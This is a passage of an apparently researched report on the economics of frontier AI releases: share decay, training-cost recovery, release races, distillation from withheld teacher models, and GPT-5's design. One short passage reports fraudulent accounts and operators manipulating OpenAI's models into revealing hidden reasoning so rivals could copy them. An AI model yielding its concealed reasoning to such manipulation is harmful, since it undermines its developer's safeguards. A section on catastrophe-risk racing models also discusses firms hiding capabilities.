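Individual launches can differ considerably from this average. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly took customers from older Sonnet models, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without immediately drawing customers from other models. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's launch, although comparable rival models also came out in those weeks.

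A developer may also release a successor because a rival has caught up. Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's, so some customers who switched to a newer Claude model might otherwise have left Anthropic.

How quickly a model loses share depends on what customers use it for. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming, which makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic. In role-play, it took 29 weeks to halve, and in translation it did not decline during the first year. Across the 277 applications they examined, older versions lost share because applications replaced them with newer ones, not because the applications that relied on them were losing traffic.

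### Customers who switch more slowly

OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch models. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Demirer and colleagues describe its customers as disproportionately young companies and compare them with businesses that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. More than half of those businesses relied on a single model in any given month. Most of those that used several still relied on one for over 90% of their usage.

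*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) lists several reasons for this dependence, including software designed around one provider and tools that work only with a particular model. It also notes that companies increasingly use software that routes requests among models, which makes switching easier. Even on OpenRouter, however, some groups of early users kept using a model far longer than people who adopted it later, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025).

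Zhang and colleagues expect model versions to lose value more slowly among businesses with contracts, but probably not in consumer products, where the developer usually makes its new model the default on release day. Those users switch versions without leaving the developer. A business with a long contract may also wait for its supplier's next model instead of moving to a rival. A developer with many such customers can therefore wait longer to release a model than one whose customers mostly resemble OpenRouter's.

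### Predicting the decline

The rate at which a version loses share follows from a standard model of consumer choice. Each product's share equals its own attractiveness divided by the combined attractiveness of all products, and attractiveness grows exponentially with capability. If every alternative improves at the same pace while one version stays the same, that version loses

θ × (1 − s) × g

log points of share a year. Here θ is the sensitivity of demand to capability, s is the version's own share, and g is the yearly growth of the frontier. The factor 1 − s appears because only the rest of the market is improving.

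Zhang and colleagues measure capability in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the models on sale differ. They estimate θ at 2.74, which means a version one unit better than another at the same price sells about 15 times as much. The frontier rose by 1.03 units a year, and the average frontier version had a 1.6% share in its first year. The formula therefore gives a loss of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78 log points a year, which leaves a version with about 6% of its original share after a year. The calculation of who gained each version's lost customers uses neither θ nor g, and gives a loss to other products of 2.56 log points.

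If a developer with 27% of the market stopped releasing models, it would lose about seven-eighths of its share in a year (2.07 log points). If all the closed developers stopped together, each would still lose about 41% (0.53 log points) as open-weight models improved.

The researchers tested the formula on twelve kinds of use, estimating demand separately for each. On average, the measured declines were close to the predictions. The fit was poor for some uses, especially translation, where the formula predicted a clear decline but the researchers found none. In programming, model versions lost share about 40% faster than predicted.

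The formula also gives a rough estimate of the share a developer loses by holding back a finished model. The model falls behind the frontier at the same rate whether or not it is on sale. If it sits unchanged for three months while rivals keep improving, it loses about 0.7 log points and launches with half the share it could have won. A one-month delay loses about a fifth of that share. The developer can reduce the loss by improving the model while it waits, and the loss is smaller where customers switch slowly.

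### Repaying a training run

Because sales fade so quickly, a version has to earn back most of its cost soon after launch. Zhang and colleagues express this as a condition:

m × M × R ≥ C.

C is the cost of developing the version, and R is its revenue in the fourth week, expressed as a yearly rate. The gross margin m is the fraction of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. M converts the initial rate of sales into lifetime revenue, with later income discounted at 10% a year.

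If the market does not grow, M is 0.40, so a version earns the equivalent of less than five months of sales at its initial rate. If the market grows roughly as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, M is between 0.53 and 0.65. To break even in that case with a 60% margin, a version needs an initial annual sales rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost. A version that cost $500 million to train would need to sell at a rate of $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year within a month of launch.

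Frontier training runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion, according to the study, so the required sales range from about $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year. For comparison, all of OpenAI's products together brought in revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year in mid-2025.

The researchers could estimate revenue and the cost of the final training run for ten closed versions. The median version's lifetime revenue, minus the cost of serving customers, was 2.6 times the cost of its final run, but the ratios ranged from 0.1 to 28 and most of the cost estimates were uncertain. Final runs cost OpenAI and Anthropic less than a tenth of what each spent on research compute in 2025, so a typical version's revenue may cover its final run but not the experiments that led to it.

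Developers can recover that research cost over several versions, because what they learn lasts longer than any single product. The study looked at 47 releases that raised a developer's capability relative to the average of the five leading developers. That gain shrank by about 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, so half or more of it remained after 12 months. These estimates are imprecise, and one of them, 0.74, has a 90% interval from 0.17 to 1.42.

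A developer can stay ahead even as its models become obsolete. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, although customers abandoned one Claude version after another.

### Why release is a race to move first

Each release has costs, such as evaluation, safety work and setting up the model for customers. Developers therefore don't release every small improvement, and they wait longer when a release costs more. But waiting is risky when a rival may release first.

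Suppose a developer has 27% of the market and its rivals are equally capable. By the study's estimates, moving 0.3 units ahead in capability raises its share by 19 percentage points, to 46%, while falling 0.3 units behind cuts it by 13 points, to 14%. Because the gain is larger than the loss, a developer whose rivals keep pace does better by jumping ahead or dropping back for a while than by matching them step by step. Economists call this a preemption game, in which each player tries to move first.

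Zhang and colleagues simulated such a game between two developers. The frontier advances steadily, and each month each developer decides whether to release a model at the frontier or keep selling its current one. The researchers based the fixed cost of a release on the cost of frontier training runs and expressed it as a percentage of the market's annual revenue. The simulated customers respond to capability as real customers did on OpenRouter.

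The researchers compared competition with a cartel, which chooses both developers' releases to maximize their combined profit, and with a planner, who chooses them to maximize profits plus the benefits to buyers.

| Cost of a release (% of annual market revenue) | Releases per developer per year: competition | Cartel | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
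| 1–3 | no stable pattern | 1.5–2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

Under competition, the developers take turns in the lead and never release in the same month. At the three lowest costs, each follows its rival after one or two months. The lead changes 8 to 12 times a year, so each developer releases four to six times, as leading developers on OpenRouter did. At costs of 4% and 6%, each developer waits five or six months after its rival's release. At costs between 1% and 3%, the simulation found no stable pattern because each developer's best response kept changing the other's, so the results don't show how often competitors would release.

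A cartel releases less often because it gains nothing when customers move from one member to the other. It profits from a new version only if that version brings in customers from outside. Competing developers also want each other's customers, so they pay for releases that a cartel would skip, much as the two firms in the earlier example overspent on training.

The planner releases more often than the competitors because it also counts the benefits to buyers. Developers do not capture all the value of a better model in the prices they charge. The study compares this uncaptured value with the profit that an improvement takes from rivals. With three equal developers holding 27% each and the remaining 19% going to open-weight and other alternatives, the ratio of lost profit to uncaptured value is

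(1 − 0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.74.

Rivals lose 74 cents of profit for every dollar of benefit that buyers receive without paying for it. The loss is smaller than the gain because some of the new customers come from open-weight models, which the researchers assume sell at cost, so they have no profit to lose. An improvement is therefore worth about 17% more to everyone together than to the developer that makes it in this calculation.

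The ratio depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, which the researchers could not measure with an experiment. Their other estimates range from 0.15 to 0.89 and all support the same conclusion. The planner also releases more often than the competitors when the researchers assume that buyers are much more sensitive to price. However, at a cost of 0.6%, it then releases six times a year instead of twelve.

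### Accidents and misuse

The result conflicts with a common belief about AI competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, argues that competitive pressure systematically undermines investment in safety when speed brings a decisive advantage. If one company cuts its testing to release sooner, its rivals feel pressure to do the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, noting that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

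The two sides disagree largely because they count different costs and benefits. The release game includes only profits and benefits to buyers, and leaves out harm from accidents and misuse. Safety testing is therefore just one of the costs of a release. If developers skipped it, releases would become cheaper and more frequent, and the planner would prefer that outcome.

If an improvement causes expected harm to others worth more than 17% of its value to the developer, and the developer doesn't pay for that harm, competition leads to too much improvement instead of too little. The threshold is higher if buyers gain more than the 0.74 ratio implies. The study doesn't estimate harm, so it can't show whether developers are above or below the threshold.

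*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes nearly the opposite choice, counting the danger of a catastrophe but not the benefits to customers. In the paper, three developers decide how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Arriving first improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Each developer therefore bears only part of the danger it creates.

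In Gan's main scenario, competing developers take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The probability of catastrophe over that period is 75%. If they agreed on the research share that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

These numbers illustrate the argument and are not estimates of the actual danger. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that developers would spend half their compute on research. If the risk started at 25%, the shared rule would reduce it to about 4%.

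Gan's result also concerns the speed of research, not the frequency of release. A developer could slow its releases while continuing to train more capable models for internal use. In Gan's model, training a stronger system is dangerous in itself, so fewer public releases would not remove the risk. Slower releases do more to reduce dangers from wide access, such as criminals using a model to find software vulnerabilities. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving defenders access first, which delays public release but not defenders' use.

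Competing developers may also hold back without a binding rule if they expect a disaster to hurt them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two profit-seeking firms whose capabilities can get ahead of safety research. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the gap between capability and safety grows. Both firms race when the danger is low, but if it is high enough, the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Developers have less incentive to pause over misuse that harms other people but leaves their business intact.

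Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that can hide new capabilities before deploying them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can react, so both firms have more reason to break an informal agreement to slow down. Keeping a strong model internal can therefore protect the public from misuse but make it harder for rivals to trust each other's restraint.

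## Large models kept back to train cheaper ones

Rivals overtake most models within months, so a developer that leaves a finished model unsold gives up much of what it could have earned. It can still recover the cost of training the model by using it to improve a cheaper one. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that Anthropic had kept back its large model Claude 3.5 Opus and used it this way. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was using to train two smaller models, and then repeatedly delayed the model's release.

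### From teacher to student

Distilling a strong model (the teacher) into a cheaper one (the student) usually takes four steps:

1. The developer collects texts or questions that resemble the student's future work.
2. It runs the teacher on them and stores the results. These can be whole answers, with or without the reasoning behind them, or the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token.
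3. It throws out poor results. For a programming problem, it can generate several solutions and keep only those that pass a test.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest.

Probabilities teach the student more than text alone. Suppose a training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra". From the text, a student learns only that "Canberra" came next. A teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 7%, so the student also learns which mistakes are plausible. It then adjusts its parameters to reduce

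λ × (mismatch with the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − λ) × (mismatch with the actual next token),

where λ sets how much the teacher counts.

A large model can also improve a smaller one by scoring its attempts during reinforcement learning.

A student model seldom gains all of its teacher's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. The comparison uses a mathematics competition for school students (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

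| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of R1's computation per token and nearly matches it on MATH, but scores 22 points lower on GPQA. Whether customers accept the cheaper model therefore depends on what they use it for. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

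### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic sold its Claude 3 models in three sizes, with Opus the largest and Sonnet the middle one. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a much improved version under the same name that October. It had promised a Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024, but The Decoder noted in May 2025 that the model had never come out.

According to SemiAnalysis's *Scaling Laws* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic finished training 3.5 Opus and the model performed well. The company then used it to generate synthetic data and to score answers for reinforcement learning. Together with user data, this significantly improved the October version of Sonnet. Sonnet cost about as much to run as before, so SemiAnalysis saw no economic reason for Anthropic to sell Opus as well.

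SemiAnalysis named no source for this account. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quoted it the following week but added no independent support. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous Anthropic employees had given a less flattering explanation in late 2024, saying that 3.5 Opus had not performed as well as expected for its size and cost. Both accounts could be accurate, since a model can be better than Sonnet, and so useful as a teacher, without being good enough to justify a much higher price.

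In January 2025, Amodei appeared to deny the story, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or costlier model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, took this to rule out synthetic data from 3.5 Opus. But Amodei also wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, between about January and April 2024. Those dates fit the June version, while SemiAnalysis was writing about the October one. Amodei did not mention Opus or distinguish between the two Sonnets, so his denial may not apply to the October version.

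Anthropic certainly did not sell 3.5 Opus, but the claim that it used the finished model to train Sonnet rests on one publication's unnamed sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described the general practice as routine among leading developers, who distill their own models into cheaper versions for customers.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd*, published on April 5, 2025, introduced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, and credited their quality to distillation from Behemoth, a larger teacher model that was still training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token. Maverick used 17 billion, so it needed about a seventeenth of the computation per token.

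Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of what the teacher model, Behemoth, cost to train. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. If Behemoth processed the 30 trillion tokens in Meta's training data, its training took about 5 × 10^25 operations. At the speed Meta reported, that is 37 million GPU-hours, or 48 days on Meta's 32,000 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $74 million, excluding experiments and post-training.

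Producing the teacher's probabilities can also take a lot of compute. Running a model takes only about a third as much compute per token as training it, but running a finished Behemoth over all 30 trillion tokens would still have taken more than five times as much as training Maverick on them. Meta avoided most of this by training the two models at the same time, a method called codistillation. Behemoth had to calculate the probabilities for its own training anyway, so Meta also used them to train Maverick. It ran Behemoth separately only for data it had added for Maverick. The drawback is that Maverick learned partly from an unfinished teacher.

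The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release from June to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough (summarized in Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor results in internal tests. Leaders of the company's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model (*Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model*).

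In *Meta Superintelligence*, SemiAnalysis blamed technical mistakes (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025). It said Behemoth processed long texts in separate blocks, which made it harder to follow a long chain of reasoning from one block to the next. During the training run, Meta also changed how the model assigned tokens to its specialized components and where the training data came from, and the team had trouble cleaning the new data. Scout and Maverick avoided some of Behemoth's design flaws, but SemiAnalysis thought their teacher's weaknesses still kept them from being the best models of their size.

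Meta does not appear to have released Behemoth. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a technical overview from January 2026, still described it only as a previewed teacher model. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came about a year after Llama 4 and was closed. Meta had evidently meant to release Behemoth and withheld it because it was disappointing, not because it was useful for distillation, though distillation did let the company get some value from the training run.

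### How an unsold model repays its training

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer has $200 million of compute for serving customers over the next year. It can train a large model for $300 million. Answering a request costs 10 cents with the large model and 1 cent with a small one, so the $200 million covers 2 billion requests with the large model or 20 billion with the small one. Distilling the large model into the small one costs $50 million. Customers would pay 12 cents for a request to the large model, 4 cents for one to the distilled model and 2 cents for one to a small model trained without distillation. Demand is high enough to use all the serving compute in each case.

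| | Large model | Small model, no teacher | Small model, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Revenue | $240 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| Serving cost | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Distillation | – | – | $50 million |
| Training the large model | $300 million | – | $300 million |
| Result | −$260 million | $200 million | $250 million |

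(The small model's ordinary training cost is the same with or without a teacher, so the table leaves it out.)

The large model loses money as a product, but the developer recovers its cost by using it to train a smaller model. Distillation lets the developer charge 2 cents more per small-model request, which covers the $350 million spent on training and distillation after 17.5 billion requests. If customers would pay only 3 cents per request for the distilled model, the large model would add just $200 million of revenue, and the developer would have done better not to train it.

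Once the developer has trained the large model, however, that $300 million is spent whatever it does next. Distillation then has to earn back only its own $50 million, which takes 2.5 billion requests at 4 cents or 5 billion at 3 cents, so even a disappointing model can be worth using as a teacher. A developer can also spread the cost over several students, as Meta did with Scout and Maverick, although Meta gave those models away and so could earn from them only indirectly.

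To match the distilled model's result, the developer would have to charge 37.5 cents per request to the large model. Some customers may have problems worth that much, and the developer can sell them the large model while everyone else uses the small one.

### Rivals that copy a released model

If a developer sells access to its best model, a rival can buy it and train its own model on the answers. Developers usually forbid this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million in just over six weeks (Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September, the number it attributed to Alibaba had reached 151 million (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught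 using Claude*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations (Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

OpenAI reported in November that it was banning thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. It also tested what copiers could learn from its models' reasoning, which it normally hides from customers. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the teacher model's full reasoning and another copy on only the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copy trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the reasoning therefore gives some protection without taking the model off the market, though copiers have tried to get around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated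 model-distillation campaign* describes operators who had been manipulating its models into revealing their reasoning since early July.

These figures measure attempts to copy models and don't show how much the copiers gained. Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in emphasizing the problem, since both want tighter US controls on exports to China. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic's accusations were meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

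Epoch AI estimated from patchy evidence that a developer training on a stronger rival's answers might need several times less compute to reach a given level across a broad range of tasks. It doubted that the saving was as large as tenfold, which was roughly the compute gap between the leading developers and their poorer rivals. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, beat similar models after training on a sixth as much data, but distillation was only part of its training method. Copied models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and a copier probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning to match the teacher's reasoning.

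Distillation needs little material, however. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and that the developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Once a developer has sold billions of answers, withdrawing the model can't take those answers back. To keep rivals from learning from the model, the developer has to hold it back from the start or restrict it to selected customers, so that rivals can copy only the weaker student model trained from it.

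In the example above, selling the large model would bring in only $40 million more than the cost of serving it. Even a modest fear of copying could outweigh that gain. But the developer would have had little reason to sell the model anyway, so an outsider could not tell whether it was held back because of the fear of copying or the small gain. No public evidence suggests that fear of copying kept 3.5 Opus or Behemoth off the market.

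### Selling now or waiting

A developer can often sell an expensive model first and a cheaper version later. It gains by holding back the expensive one only if selling it would use chips that could earn more elsewhere, or would help rivals. A sale is worthwhile if

p > v × c + d.

Here p is the price of a request, c is the cost of the compute it uses, v is what a dollar of compute would bring in if the developer used it for something else, and d is the expected loss from copying. When chips would otherwise sit idle, v is zero and almost any price is worth accepting, but v can be high when the developer is short of chips. Anthropic earned more than $5 for each dollar it spent on inference in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a request that uses 10 cents of compute would have to sell for more than 50 cents, even with no risk of copying.

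A model released a month late also loses about a fifth of the share it could have won, according to the estimates from OpenRouter. In the worked example, the distilled model earns $600 million a year above its serving cost, so losing a fifth of its customers would reduce that by $120 million. Selling the large model during that month would bring in about $3 million. If the developer doesn't have enough chips for both, it should finish the distilled version first.

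Waiting for general progress to make a model cheaper is less promising. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a graduate-level science test fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

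At a rate of 13-fold a year, costs fall by almost half in three months, but a model held back unchanged for that long loses about half of its potential market share. The developer could serve nearly twice as many requests with the same chips, but it would have about half as many customers, and rivals' costs would have fallen too. Waiting would help mainly if demand at launch far exceeded capacity. Distillation is more attractive because it can reduce a developer's costs faster than the market average.

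OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol gives an idea of how large such a reduction can be. In November 2026, it matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. At Epoch AI's average rate, a fall of that size would take about nine months. If OpenAI's own costs fell in the same proportion, it could complete nearly seven times as many tasks with the same chips. The benchmark result doesn't show whether OpenAI distilled Sol from an Astra model, or whether Sol is as good as GPT-6 Astra at work the tests leave out. OpenAI began selling Astra before it released Sol, and it still offers a newer, more capable Astra model alongside Sol.

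## OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: a smaller model, sooner

OpenAI released its largest model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025 and followed it with GPT-5 on August 7. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Before GPT-5, each numbered GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor.

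OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 from May to September 2024, according to Epoch AI. On September 12, it released o1-preview, a reasoning model improved through large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore probably finished its largest training run at about the time it publicly demonstrated a cheaper way to improve a model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023.

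GPT-4.5 disappointed many of its users. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "From OpenAI's perspective, this is a big disaster," he said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

GPT-5 combines a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The reasoning model uses more compute for each answer, so OpenAI saves capacity whenever the router sends an easy request to the fast model. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* describes this design and reports SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on pretrained models from the time of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. OpenAI has never confirmed this, but if it is true, GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o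 came almost entirely from post-training.

### Why OpenAI did not build on its largest model

Epoch AI's explanation starts with the lower cost of improving a model through post-training. Until reasoning models appeared, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, tripling post-training costs another $4 million, while tripling pretraining costs another $400 million.

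It could also use the new techniques to save money. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance, so a $22 million model could match the $202 million one. The estimate is rough because the data are limited and the saving varies between benchmarks. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5's actual cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent training Grok 4.

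This explains how a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5, but OpenAI might have done even better by applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments. Each attempt at a task during reinforcement learning takes more time and compute with a larger model. Researchers also have to find out which training methods work, design useful tasks and collect good data, all of which they could do faster with a small model. OpenAI did not have the experiments or data it would have needed to post-train a small model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5.

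OpenAI also lacked spare chips for a much larger pretraining run. A GPT-5 that followed the old pattern would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that the run would have used about half of them for three months. He told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips for customers and experiments. The run would also have been too large for any single data center except perhaps xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Other developers would have had to connect several sites, which makes training less efficient.

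A hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much compute each year. The electrical power of OpenAI's computing fleet only about tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, the fleet takes about 4.2 years to grow a hundredfold. If a final training run always takes the same share of the company's capacity, OpenAI would have been ready for a model 100 times larger in spring 2027, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. The date could be somewhat earlier because newer chips do more computing per watt.

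Finally, Epoch AI argues that waiting that long was too risky for OpenAI. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and OpenAI stood to lose revenue to its rivals. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, give some idea of the risk. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 147.5 in June 2025, and GPT-5 set a record of 150 in August. In November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1. That month, OpenAI was 2.8 points behind Google with GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5 released in October. Without the GPT-5 series, it would have been 5.6 points behind.

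Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's motives from costs and dates, so its account of the pressure from Anthropic is less certain than its account of the technical trade-off. The two factors reinforce each other, but even without rivals, a developer would have chosen the cheaper method first. Competition better explains why OpenAI released GPT-5 in August instead of spending another half-year post-training a larger model.

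### A smaller final run and a larger research budget

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

OpenAI moved compute into experiments in 2025, so looking only at its final runs would wrongly suggest that it had cut back. The move was reasonable because researchers knew a good deal about how to pretrain a large model but had only begun to learn how to use large amounts of reinforcement learning.

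Distillation makes the comparison even harder, because it is unclear whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used for its teacher. Epoch AI raises this as a general problem and gives no evidence that GPT-4.5 was used as a teacher for GPT-5.

### What OpenAI earned from GPT-5

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated OpenAI's income and costs for the 127 days when GPT-5 was its main model, from GPT-5's release until GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025. They had no figures for individual models, so the estimates cover everything OpenAI sold then, including older models such as GPT-4o.

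| August 7 to December 11, 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Inference compute and related computing costs | $4.3 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the products | $1.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Result before research and payments to Microsoft | −$0.1 billion |

After computing costs, OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue, or nearly $2 billion, but its other costs used up all of that. The result could plausibly range from a loss of 30% of revenue to a profit of 10%, mainly because nobody outside the company knows how much staff pay belongs to research. OpenAI also reportedly owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an earlier agreement, which would have added about $1.2 billion to the loss.

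Based on these figures, OpenAI may also have preferred a small model because it would cost less to run. If each answer had taken about 40% more compute, and OpenAI had served the same customers at the same prices, computing costs would have consumed its entire revenue. It could not have passed all of the increase on to its users, because 40% to 50% of its inference compute served people who paid nothing. Epoch AI agrees that running costs may have influenced the choice but is unsure how much, since OpenAI could also have trained a larger model and distilled it into a smaller one.

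Whether GPT-5 repaid its development depends on how much of OpenAI's research spending is counted as part of its cost. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute, $4.6 billion on staff and about $1 billion on data. Sevilla and colleagues counted everything OpenAI spent on research between the release of o3 on April 16 and the release of GPT-5 on August 7. They estimated this at about $5.3 billion by assuming that spending grew steadily through the year. The $1.8 billion left after computing costs covered about a third of that. At the same rate, GPT-5 would have had to be OpenAI's main model for a full year to cover all of it.

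Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three and a half months, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 after only four. Sevilla and colleagues also counted GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 as one product. By early March 2026, its gross profit had reached about $4 billion, but its development cost had risen to more than $7 billion.

Counting four months of research spending as a cost of GPT-5 is somewhat arbitrary. Some of that money paid for work on later models, and some of the work behind GPT-5 dated back to o1 and earlier. If GPT-5 had to repay only its final run, the gross profit would have been more than enough. Final runs took just under a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If the share was the same in 2025, final runs cost less than $300 million between April and August, and the gross profit was at least six times that.

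Neither calculation shows whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-5 when it did. By August it had already spent the development money, and waiting would not have recovered it. The release was worthwhile if it brought in or kept more revenue than a later, larger model would have. Company-wide accounts can't show this, because many ChatGPT subscribers would have kept paying for a few more months without GPT-5. Programmers and companies that could easily switch to Claude would have been less willing to wait.

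### Whether larger pretraining had stopped paying

Many people offered a simpler explanation for GPT-5's size, which was that larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough. Headlines in late 2024 had declared scaling dead for this reason, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 seemed to confirm it. xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI also found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year.

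Defenders of pretraining answered that developers had simply found a cheaper way to improve their models. Transformer reported that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "waiting for reasoning to catch up". On this view, developers would return to larger pretraining runs once the easy gains from reinforcement learning were gone. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a good model without the better training methods its rivals were developing.

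OpenAI published evidence on this question in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's pretrained models predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the figures would help competitors see where the company stood, but that the industry urgently needed shared measures for safety.

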